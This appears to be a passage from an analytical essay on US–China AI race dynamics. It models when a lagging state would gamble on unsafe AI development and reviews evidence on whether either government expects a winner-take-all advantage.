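$$h\,[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c]<(1-h)(r_1-r_2)$$

With the numbers above and a $B$ of 0, the bracket equals 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, careful development has to yield only about 1.1 more per round to prevent a race, compared with 10 more if the chance is 50%. So countries that think AGI is far away have more reason to care about how well they use the AI they already have.

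Abraham and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the model combines the gains from inventing AGI with those from adopting it. They note that China may be concentrating on adoption while the United States concentrates on frontier models. If adopting first-rate systems built by others were more profitable than building them, $B$ would exceed $A$ and neither country would want to hurry.

### When careful development can win

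Whether careful development earns more in the meantime depends partly on accidents. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, Jackson (2026) argues that countries should subtract losses from accidents, misuse and disruption when counting the benefits of AI. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Adding autonomous AI to power grids, supply chains and government offices would create many such systems.

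If gains from AI spread gradually, the first country to build advanced AI receives a stream of benefits and losses instead of a single prize. Suppose advanced AI brings a country benefits of 10 a year. The leader gets it first but loses 4 a year to accidents, which leaves 6. The laggard gets it three years later but is better prepared and loses only 2 a year, which leaves 8. Twelve years after the leader gets AI, the laggard's total net benefits catch up with the leader's, and they are higher from then on.

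The laggard could instead skip safety work and get AI at the same time as the leader. If this raised its losses from accidents to 7 a year, it would keep only 3. Within five years, it would be worse off than if it had arrived late. When gains spread gradually, caution gives the laggard a chance of overtaking the leader, which it would not have in a winner-take-all race. Cautious lending similarly helped some weak Italian banks recover.

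Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical, and nobody knows how much damage accidents with advanced AI will cause. That damage could also cross borders, so a well-prepared laggard might still suffer from the leader's accidents. More fundamentally, the argument assumes that the leader will let the laggard keep competing. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could stop it, which is what a ruler with a winner-take-all belief fears.

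In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre describe five AI races. Four are races to innovate, to bring AI into the armed forces, to bring it into the economy, and to shape the global market for it. The fifth is a race to the bottom, which both sides should want to avoid. A state that trails in innovation but leads in adoption may not think it is losing, and if it doesn't, it has no reason to gamble to escape defeat.

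### Ding on diffusion and national power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives historical reasons for expecting adoption to matter more than invention. The book concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve work in many industries. In Ding's view, the advantage goes to countries that spread a new technology through their whole economy, while the usual account is that a country rises by dominating a few new industries before its rivals do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* compares Ding's view to a marathon and the usual account to a sprint.

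In the late nineteenth century, for instance, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American industry, helped by a large supply of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but it never overtook the United States, where computers spread more widely through the economy.

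RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) applies the argument to AI. It criticises American national security circles for expecting a sprint to AGI that ends within a few years, and proposes a strategy for an "AI diffusion marathon" instead. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Ding argued that China is weaker at spreading technologies than at inventing them. If he is right, a Chinese laboratory breakthrough would change the balance of power less than one might expect from a ranking of the two countries' best models.

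If Ding is right, a lagging state has less to gain from risky research. A breakthrough brings little power until firms and public agencies learn to use it, and the rival can learn to use it too. Training engineers and reorganising companies takes years and gives a desperate state few chances to gamble.

The stakes are still large if AI spreads slowly. After 40 years, an economy that grows 3% a year will be about one and a half times as large as if it had grown 2% a year. A country that adopts AI poorly could still decline a long way, only more slowly than one that loses a short race. AI might also break the historical pattern of gradual spread because, unlike electricity, it could carry out research and help factories reorganise. The more of that work AI can do, the less a country's existing supply of engineers may limit how fast it benefits.

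### The value of competing later

A state that is declining slowly will have more chances to recover, but a failed gamble can destroy them. It may use up the state's budget, lose the state its best researchers or cause an accident that turns the public against AI. These later chances give the state a reason to be cautious, as franchise value did for weak but solvent banks.

Let $K$ be the value of remaining able to compete, and $z$ the amount by which the gamble raises the chance of losing that ability. Leaving disasters aside, the gamble pays if

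$$W(q-p)>zK$$

Suppose the laggard drops out for good if it ends up more than five units behind. This almost never happens with safe research, but it happens 20% of the time with risky research, about as often as the gamble succeeds. If the winner of the present race takes the whole prize of 1, the laggard should gamble only if its later chances are worth less than about 0.89. If the winner takes only a fifth of the prize ($W = 0.2$), that threshold falls to about 0.18.

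A ruler who thinks this is the last race sets $K$ at zero. The winner-take-all belief therefore encourages gambling both by making the present prize larger and by leaving nothing to save for later.

Patience can make a state more or less willing to gamble, depending on whether it can recover from failure. In Anderson and Cabral's model, a player whose gamble fails stays in the race and can try again, so patience encourages laggards to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and more patient firms are more inclined to slow down. A patient government might therefore bet heavily on an unproven chip design but still refuse to skip safety tests.

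$K$ deters a laggard from gambling only if being careful preserves it. If the leader is pulling away so fast that a careful laggard will soon be unable to compete, gambling may be the only way to save its later chances. The value of those chances then adds to the prize for a successful gamble, as the value of its franchise does for an insolvent bank.

### Gains that compound

Leaders are more likely to pull away if gains from AI compound. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm earns profits continuously rather than winning a prize for finishing first. Its profits grow exponentially with its own capability and shrink as its rival advances. The growth is smooth, but each step in capability adds more than the last because it raises profits by a fixed percentage.

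Their firms advance at speeds they choose, without luck, so they have no risky research to bet on. If we add luck, the exponential payoff can make a bad bet worthwhile by itself. Suppose a state's gains are $e^{aX}$, where $X$ is its position relative to the leader and $a$ is the growth rate per unit. If $X$ follows a bell curve with average $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the average gain is

$$E\left[e^{aX}\right]=e^{\,am+a^2s^2/2}$$

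For the laggard two units behind, risky research lowers $m$ by 0.5 and raises $s$ from 1 to 3. This raises its average gain if $4a^2$ exceeds $0.5a$, which happens when $a$ is above 0.125, or about 13% per unit. If each unit is worth 35% more than the last, the laggard gambles even without a floor or a prize for first place, because its average gain is 0.71 with risky research and 0.57 with safe research, where 1 is the gain from being level.

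Most of that advantage comes from rare, very large successes, and a government might not value those in proportion to their size. If it values every doubling of its gains equally, whether from 1 to 2 or from 50 to 100, then the value it places on exponential gains grows only linearly, and the gamble again isn't worth taking. Steep growth therefore gives a ruler who wants as much power as possible more reason to gamble than one who wants the country to be secure and reasonably rich.

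AI that improves itself could make growth even steeper. Stafford and Trager cite the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in the 1960s that such a machine might quickly reach abilities far beyond human understanding. They add that this may never happen, since each improvement could be harder to find than the last.

### Military thresholds

Gains from AI can also spread gradually through the economy while military power changes in jumps. Stafford and Trager contrast races to build more of a known weapon with races to invent a new one. When countries build more of a known weapon, each addition matters less than the one before. For example, a country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from more warheads. In a race to invent a new weapon, however, almost succeeding is worth very little.

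A ruler could therefore agree with Ding about the economy and still gamble for military reasons. In the first example, the laggard took the mildest gamble once 22% of its payoff depended on finishing first. A ruler might expect three quarters of AI's value to spread and the other quarter to lie in a military capability that only the first state would ever have. That ruler could accept the same gamble.

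A state that crosses a military threshold second may still gain a great deal. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and soon had its own deterrent. A laggard that expects to reach the threshold a few years late has reason to gamble only if it fears what the leader might do in the meantime. That fear will be greater if the leader could use the new weapon to disarm the laggard or sabotage its research.

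### Benefits that keep a laggard in the race

Near-term gains from AI can also give a state a reason to keep competing when it has no hope of finishing first. In Stafford and Trager's model, two states accumulate discoveries, any of which might be the breakthrough to transformative AI. Each discovery also brings immediate benefits of $b$ per period. The leader receives all of these benefits until the laggard makes the same discovery, after which the two states split them. Research costs 1 per period and succeeds with probability $\nu$. It can also cause accidents, with an expected loss of $k$ to each state.

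A laggard that is hopelessly far behind has only the near-term benefits to consider. The model's assumptions imply that it keeps doing research if

$$\frac{\nu b}{2}\cdot\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}>1+k$$

where $\beta$ is how much a state values the next period relative to the present one. If $\beta$ is 0.95, $\nu$ is 25% and accidents cost nothing, the laggard drops out when $b$ is below about 0.42. Above that, it stays in at any distance, unless the leader offers it something to stop.

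A lagging state isn't gambling for resurrection if its research brings enough benefit to be worth doing even if it doesn't win the race. But its research still causes accidents, and it might make the breakthrough by chance. Gradual gains can therefore weaken each state's reason to take desperate risks while increasing the number of states whose research endangers others.

The technology-sharing pact described earlier could remove the laggard's reason to do its own research. Stafford and Trager find that such a pact can work where paying the laggard to stay out fails. If the leader only pays, the gap keeps growing until the laggard is no threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader instead passes on an older discovery each time it makes a new one, the gap stays the same, so the laggard could resume racing if the leader broke its promise.

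Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The first American and Soviet draft mainly banned the spread of nuclear weapons, and many states without them objected that they would get nothing in return. The final version promised these states access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager think the promise helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine, although they also cite evidence that states that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons. Sharing the benefits of AI without the danger may be even harder, since the same model can often do both civilian and military work.

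## Who expects a decisive advantage from AI, and on what grounds

A lagging state's incentive to gamble depends on what its ruler expects to happen if it loses, whether or not the ruler is right. Many people in and around the American AI industry hold the winner-take-all belief, but the United States is ahead. China is behind, and there is little public evidence that its government shares the belief. It might come to believe it, either because the argument for a decisive strategic advantage is convincing or because the United States acts as if it were true.

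### From faster research to military dominance

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements by people who expect the first state with superintelligence to dominate all others, and sets out the reasoning behind that view. They expect AI to take over most of the work of AI research, which then speeds up enormously. The first state to reach this point gains a growing lead over its rivals. It uses its AI to invent and build new weapons, and eventually it can disarm everyone else with little loss to itself. This reasoning assumes that the state stays in control of its AI.

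*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) illustrates the first step with an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. A company could run 10,000 copies of it around the clock. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

Suppose the laggard is six months behind when the leader achieves this tenfold speed-up. Over the next six months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in five years, while the laggard only reaches the point where the leader's speed-up began. The gap grows from six months' worth of progress to five years' worth. But the laggard is still only six months behind in time, and will stay so if it can follow the same path. The leader therefore has six months to turn its lead into power or to stop the laggard from following.

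*The Free World Must Prevail* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how large a gap in military technology would be decisive. By its account, the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq and destroyed Iraq's army, the world's fourth largest, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, and Iraq lost more than 3,000. The table shows how much a leader would have to speed up military research to open a 20-year gap.

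| Leader's head start | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 times |
| 1 year | 20 times |
| 6 months | 40 times |
| 2 months | 120 times |

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, a little over ten times the normal pace, a two-year lead would be enough for a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI improves fast enough. That would require either a far greater speed-up or a weapon that doesn't have to be manufactured. Hacking is the best candidate for such a weapon, because an AI could attack a rival's military networks as soon as it had the ability. New drones would need factories first, though Aschenbrenner expects robots to build those quickly.

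Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but China does and could use them to retaliate against an attack. Aschenbrenner thinks a superintelligent AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, sabotage them with tiny drones and shoot down any missiles that were still launched. He mentions Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when the defenders stopped 99% of about 300 drones and missiles. If all of those had carried nuclear warheads, the 1% that got through would have caused about three nuclear explosions.

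An attacker would therefore need to do better than that. Suppose a state has 300 nuclear missiles, and a surprise attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average three survive, and there is a 95% chance that at least one does. If missile defences then have a 99% chance of stopping each survivor, the chance that any gets through falls to about 3%. The attacker needs both the strike and the defences to work almost perfectly, with weapons it has never tried against a nuclear power. The real risk would probably be higher, because this calculation treats each missile's survival as independent, and a single overlooked submarine can carry a dozen missiles.

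*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for a lesser advantage, "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could, for instance, wreck its rival's power grid and other infrastructure with a cyberattack but couldn't safely destroy the rival's nuclear weapons. A laggard that expected nothing worse than this would expect to keep its independence even if it lost the race, so it would have more reason to avoid a shared disaster.

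### Ways for a laggard to catch up

The leading state might never get far enough ahead to have a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a very advanced AI could be decisive against today's AI without being decisive against one slightly less advanced. If AI improved in 30 steps, a state at step 30 might dominate a rival at step 15 but not one at step 29.

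They give several reasons to think a laggard could stay close. Advancing AI may be harder than following, especially if extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. The laggard can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a better one. It can steal from the leader too, since AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and stopping a top-priority operation by a powerful state takes level five. If these methods fail, the laggard can sabotage the leader's data centres.

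Aschenbrenner agrees about the theft, and warns that China could copy a finished American model and then overtake the United States by being less careful with it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a small lead would be decisive, since a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it overnight. He wants American laboratories to lock down their secrets. If this worked, it would remove one of the main ways AI spreads, so the winner's advantage depends partly on the leader's own policy.

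Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state which loses control of a rapidly improving AI has no strategic advantage. The risk of losing control makes domination by the leader less likely, but the laggard would also suffer in the resulting disaster.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a different doubt about decisive advantage. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends mostly on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would give a state that is behind much of the leader's capability.

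Kapoor and colleagues don't think AI can yet do open-ended AI research by itself. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended work and on tasks whose results are easy to check. However, much of AI research is easy to check, because a better training method produces a better score. AI could therefore speed up the field considerably before it can write a paper that experts would accept.

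The argument that AI will be adopted slowly applies to some weapons better than others. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Armies usually test new equipment for years and have to train people to use it, so there is strong reason to doubt that drone swarms would suddenly change the balance of power. The argument is weaker for a cyberattack, which a small team could launch with a single model. A government might also skip the usual tests if it thought it was about to lose.

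### Evidence from 2026

Recent data offer some support for the first step of the argument. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since 2022, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the further training that makes it useful. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If capability improved in step with loss, a six-month lead would now be worth as much progress as a lead of three and a half years was before.

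People disagree about what caused the acceleration. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then used two years of accumulated research all at once. If so, people did most of that research, and the acceleration should fade once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas it should continue or grow if AI is doing the research. Data from the next year or two may settle the question.

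Pretraining loss also leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and published the company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's.

Leads between companies have not lasted so far. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter nostalgebraist compared OpenAI and Anthropic on an index that combines many tests of AI models. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, which put it ahead. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled in late 2025, and it caught up and took the lead. This looks more like one improvement reaching two companies at different times than like a lead that helps the leader pull further ahead. Amadori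 and colleagues quote a document for investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. It's too early to say whether this was wrong, but the lead has since passed from one company to another.

Both companies are American, though, and can buy the same chips. American export controls keep the most advanced chips from Chinese companies, and Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produces far fewer than its American competitor Nvidia.

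How much the shortage of chips matters depends on where progress comes from. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities, although computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, the research group that Cotra and colleagues wrote for, who also attributes much of the recent acceleration to more efficient use of computing power. Algorithms can spread through publications, departing employees and spies, but a state that copies them still needs chips to run them.

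Distillation may also have helped Chinese developers keep up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention accusations that a developer had distilled a competitor's model through ordinary access to it, and think that this could eliminate a substantial part of a leader's advantage. It is hard to judge how much distillation has contributed, because American companies have an interest in blaming it and Chinese companies have an interest in playing it down.

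A follower can only distil a model that it can use. OpenAI's data include an internal model alongside the released ones, and a company that expected its next model to be decisive could keep that one internal too. Distillation therefore supports the view that AI has spread quickly so far, but it is weaker evidence that the models that would matter most in a winner-take-all race would spread as quickly.

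A foreign government would have trouble judging all this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills AI needs for AI research are also getting harder to measure. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators had unusual access to the company but still found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Chinese officials, who have seen less, could reasonably conclude either that the United States is about to pull far ahead or that it isn't.

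### What the American government appears to believe

The clearest official statement of the winner-take-all view is in the 2024 report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created. The report recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. According to Mateusz's summary, the journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the report for citing no evidence that China intended to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

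Hendrycks and colleagues criticise the plan because it would give China every reason to attack or sabotage the project instead of waiting to see whether the United States achieved dominance or lost control. They argue that satellites could easily spot the project and that a large share of the researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens. The commission can only make recommendations, so its report shows that the belief had reached Washington, not that the government had adopted it.

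The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win". According to its opening paragraph, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, which is less than a decisive advantage over other states. The plan also encourages American companies to release open models, which anyone in China could download, and promotes exports of American AI to allies. These policies make more sense for a government that wants its companies to dominate a world market than for one that thinks the first state to build AGI will rule the others.

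According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, President Donald Trump declared in 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States was leading China and would continue to do so. These statements could mean that he expects a decisive advantage from AI, but a politician could also say the same about an ordinary industry such as steel or shipbuilding.

The administration's actions suggest that it believes in a winner-take-all race less firmly than its slogans imply. In December 2025, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that thought the winner would take everything would have reason to refuse such sales, because the chips could help its rival win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* accordingly concludes that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. The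 sales are not conclusive evidence, since officials may have hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, or may have thought the chips were not good enough to change the outcome.

Government budgets are harder to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP, a share worth more than $100 billion today. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found relatively little government investment in frontier AI as of 2025. But American companies were already spending enormous sums on it, so even a government with a firm winner-take-all belief might have seen no need to fund it. In November 2025, Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research, the Genesis Mission. He compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its stated purpose is to speed up scientific discovery, not to build AGI.

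Some of the people who advise or lobby the government hold the belief much more firmly. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University Press, urges the "Free World" to win the race to AGI and recommends that the military advise policymakers accordingly. Technology companies have a commercial reason to talk about a race, because a race is an argument against regulating them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares their lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats to get policies that suited them. The belief may still be sincere, but this incentive makes public statements a poor guide to how many officials would stake the country on it.

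### What the Chinese government appears to believe

China's main plans for AI focus on using it. In 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 aims to bring AI into industry, science, public services and daily life, and targets 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. At an April 2025 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, Xi Jinping asked for AI development to focus on applications and warned of unprecedented risks.

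In April 2023, China's Politburo called for attention to the development of what official translations usually render as "artificial general intelligence". The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task, so the statement doesn't show that the leadership expects a machine with human abilities, let alone one that would let a state dominate the world.

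Outside observers mostly reach the same conclusion. Mateusz found in early 2025 that the Communist Party had not taken a clear position on seeking a decisive advantage through AI, and treated AI as one priority among many. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that neither official rhetoric nor public evidence on investment supports the idea that China is racing to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still gave this assessment in October 2026. These readings are less independent than they look, because two of that paper's three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, and both papers rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh.

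Chinese companies have been more ambitious than their government. Amadori and colleagues cite the chief executive of Alibaba, who said in 2025 that AGI was now the company's primary objective. But the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI: The AI Existential Risk Essays*, looked for Chinese counterparts to the long essays in which American AI executives describe superintelligence and its dangers, and found none.

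Alibaba's goal should not be read as state policy. The Chinese government has great power over the country's technology companies, and if it expected superintelligence to decide the country's fate, it would probably not let them give away their best work. Yet Alibaba and other Chinese companies have published many of their models for anyone to download. The government might tolerate this because free models help China win users from American companies, which is again how a state competing for a market would behave.

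China's spending on chips doesn't show whether its government holds a winner-take-all belief either. In 2024, the government set up the third phase of its national semiconductor fund, worth 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. A government with a winner-take-all belief would want its own chips, but so would one that expected AI to spread gradually and worried that the United States would cut off its supplies. If China gathered its best researchers and most of its computing power in a single project and stopped publishing results, that would be stronger evidence of a winner-take-all belief.

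None of this rules out a secret programme or a private conviction among a few leaders. The Chinese leadership debates important questions behind closed doors, and a laggard planning a gamble would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Still, a programme large enough to compete with the American companies would need huge amounts of chips and electricity, which are hard to hide. Most likely, China's leaders expect AI to bring large gains that build up over time, and would hate to be second but think they could survive it.

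By contrast, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, places Washington and Beijing in what Tan called the "suicide region", where both know that AGI is unsafe but fear the other side's AGI even more. That conclusion follows if both governments believe that the winner takes everything and that a careful state would be just as exposed to disaster as a reckless one. Public evidence does not show that Beijing believes either.

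### When only the leader expects to win everything

If these readings are right, the leader is closer to a winner-take-all belief than the laggard is. This is safer than the reverse, because the laggard is the one that might gamble for resurrection. In the earlier example of a state two units behind, with $C = 1$, a laggard that expects to lose only a fifth of the prize by coming second ($W = 0.2$) should accept a disaster risk of up to 9%, compared with up to 45% if it held a winner-take-all belief.

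The leader may not realise this. If it assumes that the laggard shares its belief, it will expect the laggard to be desperate when it is only disappointed, and may cut its own safety in response. This is because the $W$ and $C$ in the earlier formula for the leader's safety level, $\Delta(1+C)/W$, are the laggard's, so the leader's decision depends on its estimate of them.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the laggard's $C$ is 1. A leader that thinks the laggard's $W$ is 1 chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. If it knew that the laggard's $W$ was only 0.2, it could be completely safe. The entire risk comes from the leader's mistake about what the laggard believes, since the laggard does nothing reckless and neither side is gambling for resurrection.

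American intelligence agencies could reduce that risk by finding out what Chinese officials expect from AI. Chinese officials could also help by saying more about their expectations, although the United States might dismiss reassuring statements as deception.

The race would become more dangerous if the United States fell behind China, because many influential Americans think that second place means subjugation. Aschenbrenner considers it possible that the United States will fall behind. China built about as much new electricity capacity in the past decade as the United States has in total, and could use it to power larger data centres. His essay also predicts that with a lead of only two months, the United States would "almost certainly race, no holds barred", although it describes the dangers of doing so at length. If an American government would do that when barely ahead, it would probably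 take even greater risks from behind.

### How the belief could reach the laggard

Suppose a laggard expects the gains from AI to spread widely ($W = 0.2$) but thinks the winner might take everything ($W = 1$). As before, it is two units behind, its $C$ is 1, its rival is careful and only a finished AI is dangerous. The risk it should accept rises steadily with the probability it assigns to the winner taking everything, so its behaviour can change before it is certain that it was wrong.

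| Laggard's probability that the winner takes all | Average $W$ | Highest disaster risk it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 9% |
| 25% | 0.4 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.6 | 27% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 45% |

The leader's behaviour can change that probability if the laggard thinks the leader knows something it doesn't. Imagine that the leader restricts exports of chips. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability,

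$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

where $a$ is how likely the leader would be to impose the restrictions if it had good reason to think that the winner takes all, and $b$ is how likely it would be to impose them otherwise.

Suppose the laggard starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the winner takes all. It thinks the leader would restrict chips 90% of the time if the leader had good grounds for believing this, and 60% of the time without them, because rivals often restrict each other's access to technology. Seeing the leader restrict chips then raises the laggard's estimate only to 14%. If the laggard thinks the leader would restrict chips just 10% of the time without good grounds, its estimate rises to 50%, and the disaster risk it accepts roughly doubles, from 13% to 27%.

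By this logic, speeches probably have little effect, because American politicians would talk about beating China anyway. A laggard that attributes such talk to lobbying should learn nothing from it about the technology. Expensive actions would be more convincing if they were hard to explain unless the leader expected a decisive advantage from AI. If the American government took over the leading AI companies and stopped them from selling their best models, Chinese officials would surely wonder what it had learned about the technology.

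Export controls can also raise the winner's advantage, $W$, without changing anyone's view of the technology. A laggard may judge AI correctly but expect to get 80% of the value of winning even if it loses, by buying or copying what the leader builds. If restrictions cut this to 40%, $W$ rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the highest acceptable disaster risk rises from 9% to 27%.

But the controls may leave the laggard too far behind to make a gamble worthwhile, at least if AI becomes dangerous before it is finished. The worst controls could therefore be those that slow the laggard a little but convince it that it will be shut out for good.

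### Evidence that states learn from their rivals

The race for the atomic bomb offers some evidence that states pick up such beliefs from each other. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Spies reported the same. The Soviet Union started a small programme, but it made the bomb a top priority only in August 1945, after the United States had destroyed Hiroshima. Secrecy and espionage were enough to arouse interest, and it took a demonstration to bring about an all-out effort. (The Soviet Union was also fighting for survival until 1945 and had little to spare, which may explain much of the delay.)

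Aschenbrenner expects something similar with AI. He predicts that the Chinese leadership will "take note" once AI automates much of software engineering and the companies that build it become enormously valuable. If he is right, the leading state cannot stop the belief from spreading by choosing its words carefully, because the technology would be the evidence. But impressive AI would only be evidence that AI is powerful. Chinese officials could be deeply impressed and still expect to have the same abilities a year later, as they have in the past.

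The Politburo made its statement about general AI in April 2023, after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. China's leaders may have been responding to the restrictions, to ChatGPT or to both. The semiconductor fund also grew after the restrictions, but China had started it in 2014, so the timing does not show that the restrictions caused the growth.

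Researchers could look for better evidence in Chinese officials' writings and party journals. If American statements and restrictions spread the belief in a decisive advantage, mentions of it should become more common after events such as the commission's report and the Action Plan. If demonstrations of what AI can do matter more, the increase should follow major advances in AI, including Chinese ones. Official texts are an imperfect record of what leaders think, but a change in them would at least show which arguments were circulating.

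Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their doubts about a decisive advantage with payoffs in which each state gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but with these payoffs a state that races never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better if its rival races. Their case for restraint therefore relies on their further claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Whether the United States should hold back for fear of provoking China depends on how strong that effect is.

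Let $p$ be the chance that the rival races if the state holds back, and $p'$ the chance if the state races. Holding back is better if

$$3(1-p) > 3(1-p') + p' \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p' > 1.5\,p$$

On these payoffs, the United States should hold back if its own racing would raise the chance that China races from 20% to more than 30%, or from 60% to more than 90%. If China would race more than two thirds of the time anyway, restraint cannot be the better choice. The argument for restraint therefore gets weaker as the Chinese government stops expecting the gains from AI to spread and comes to share the American belief.
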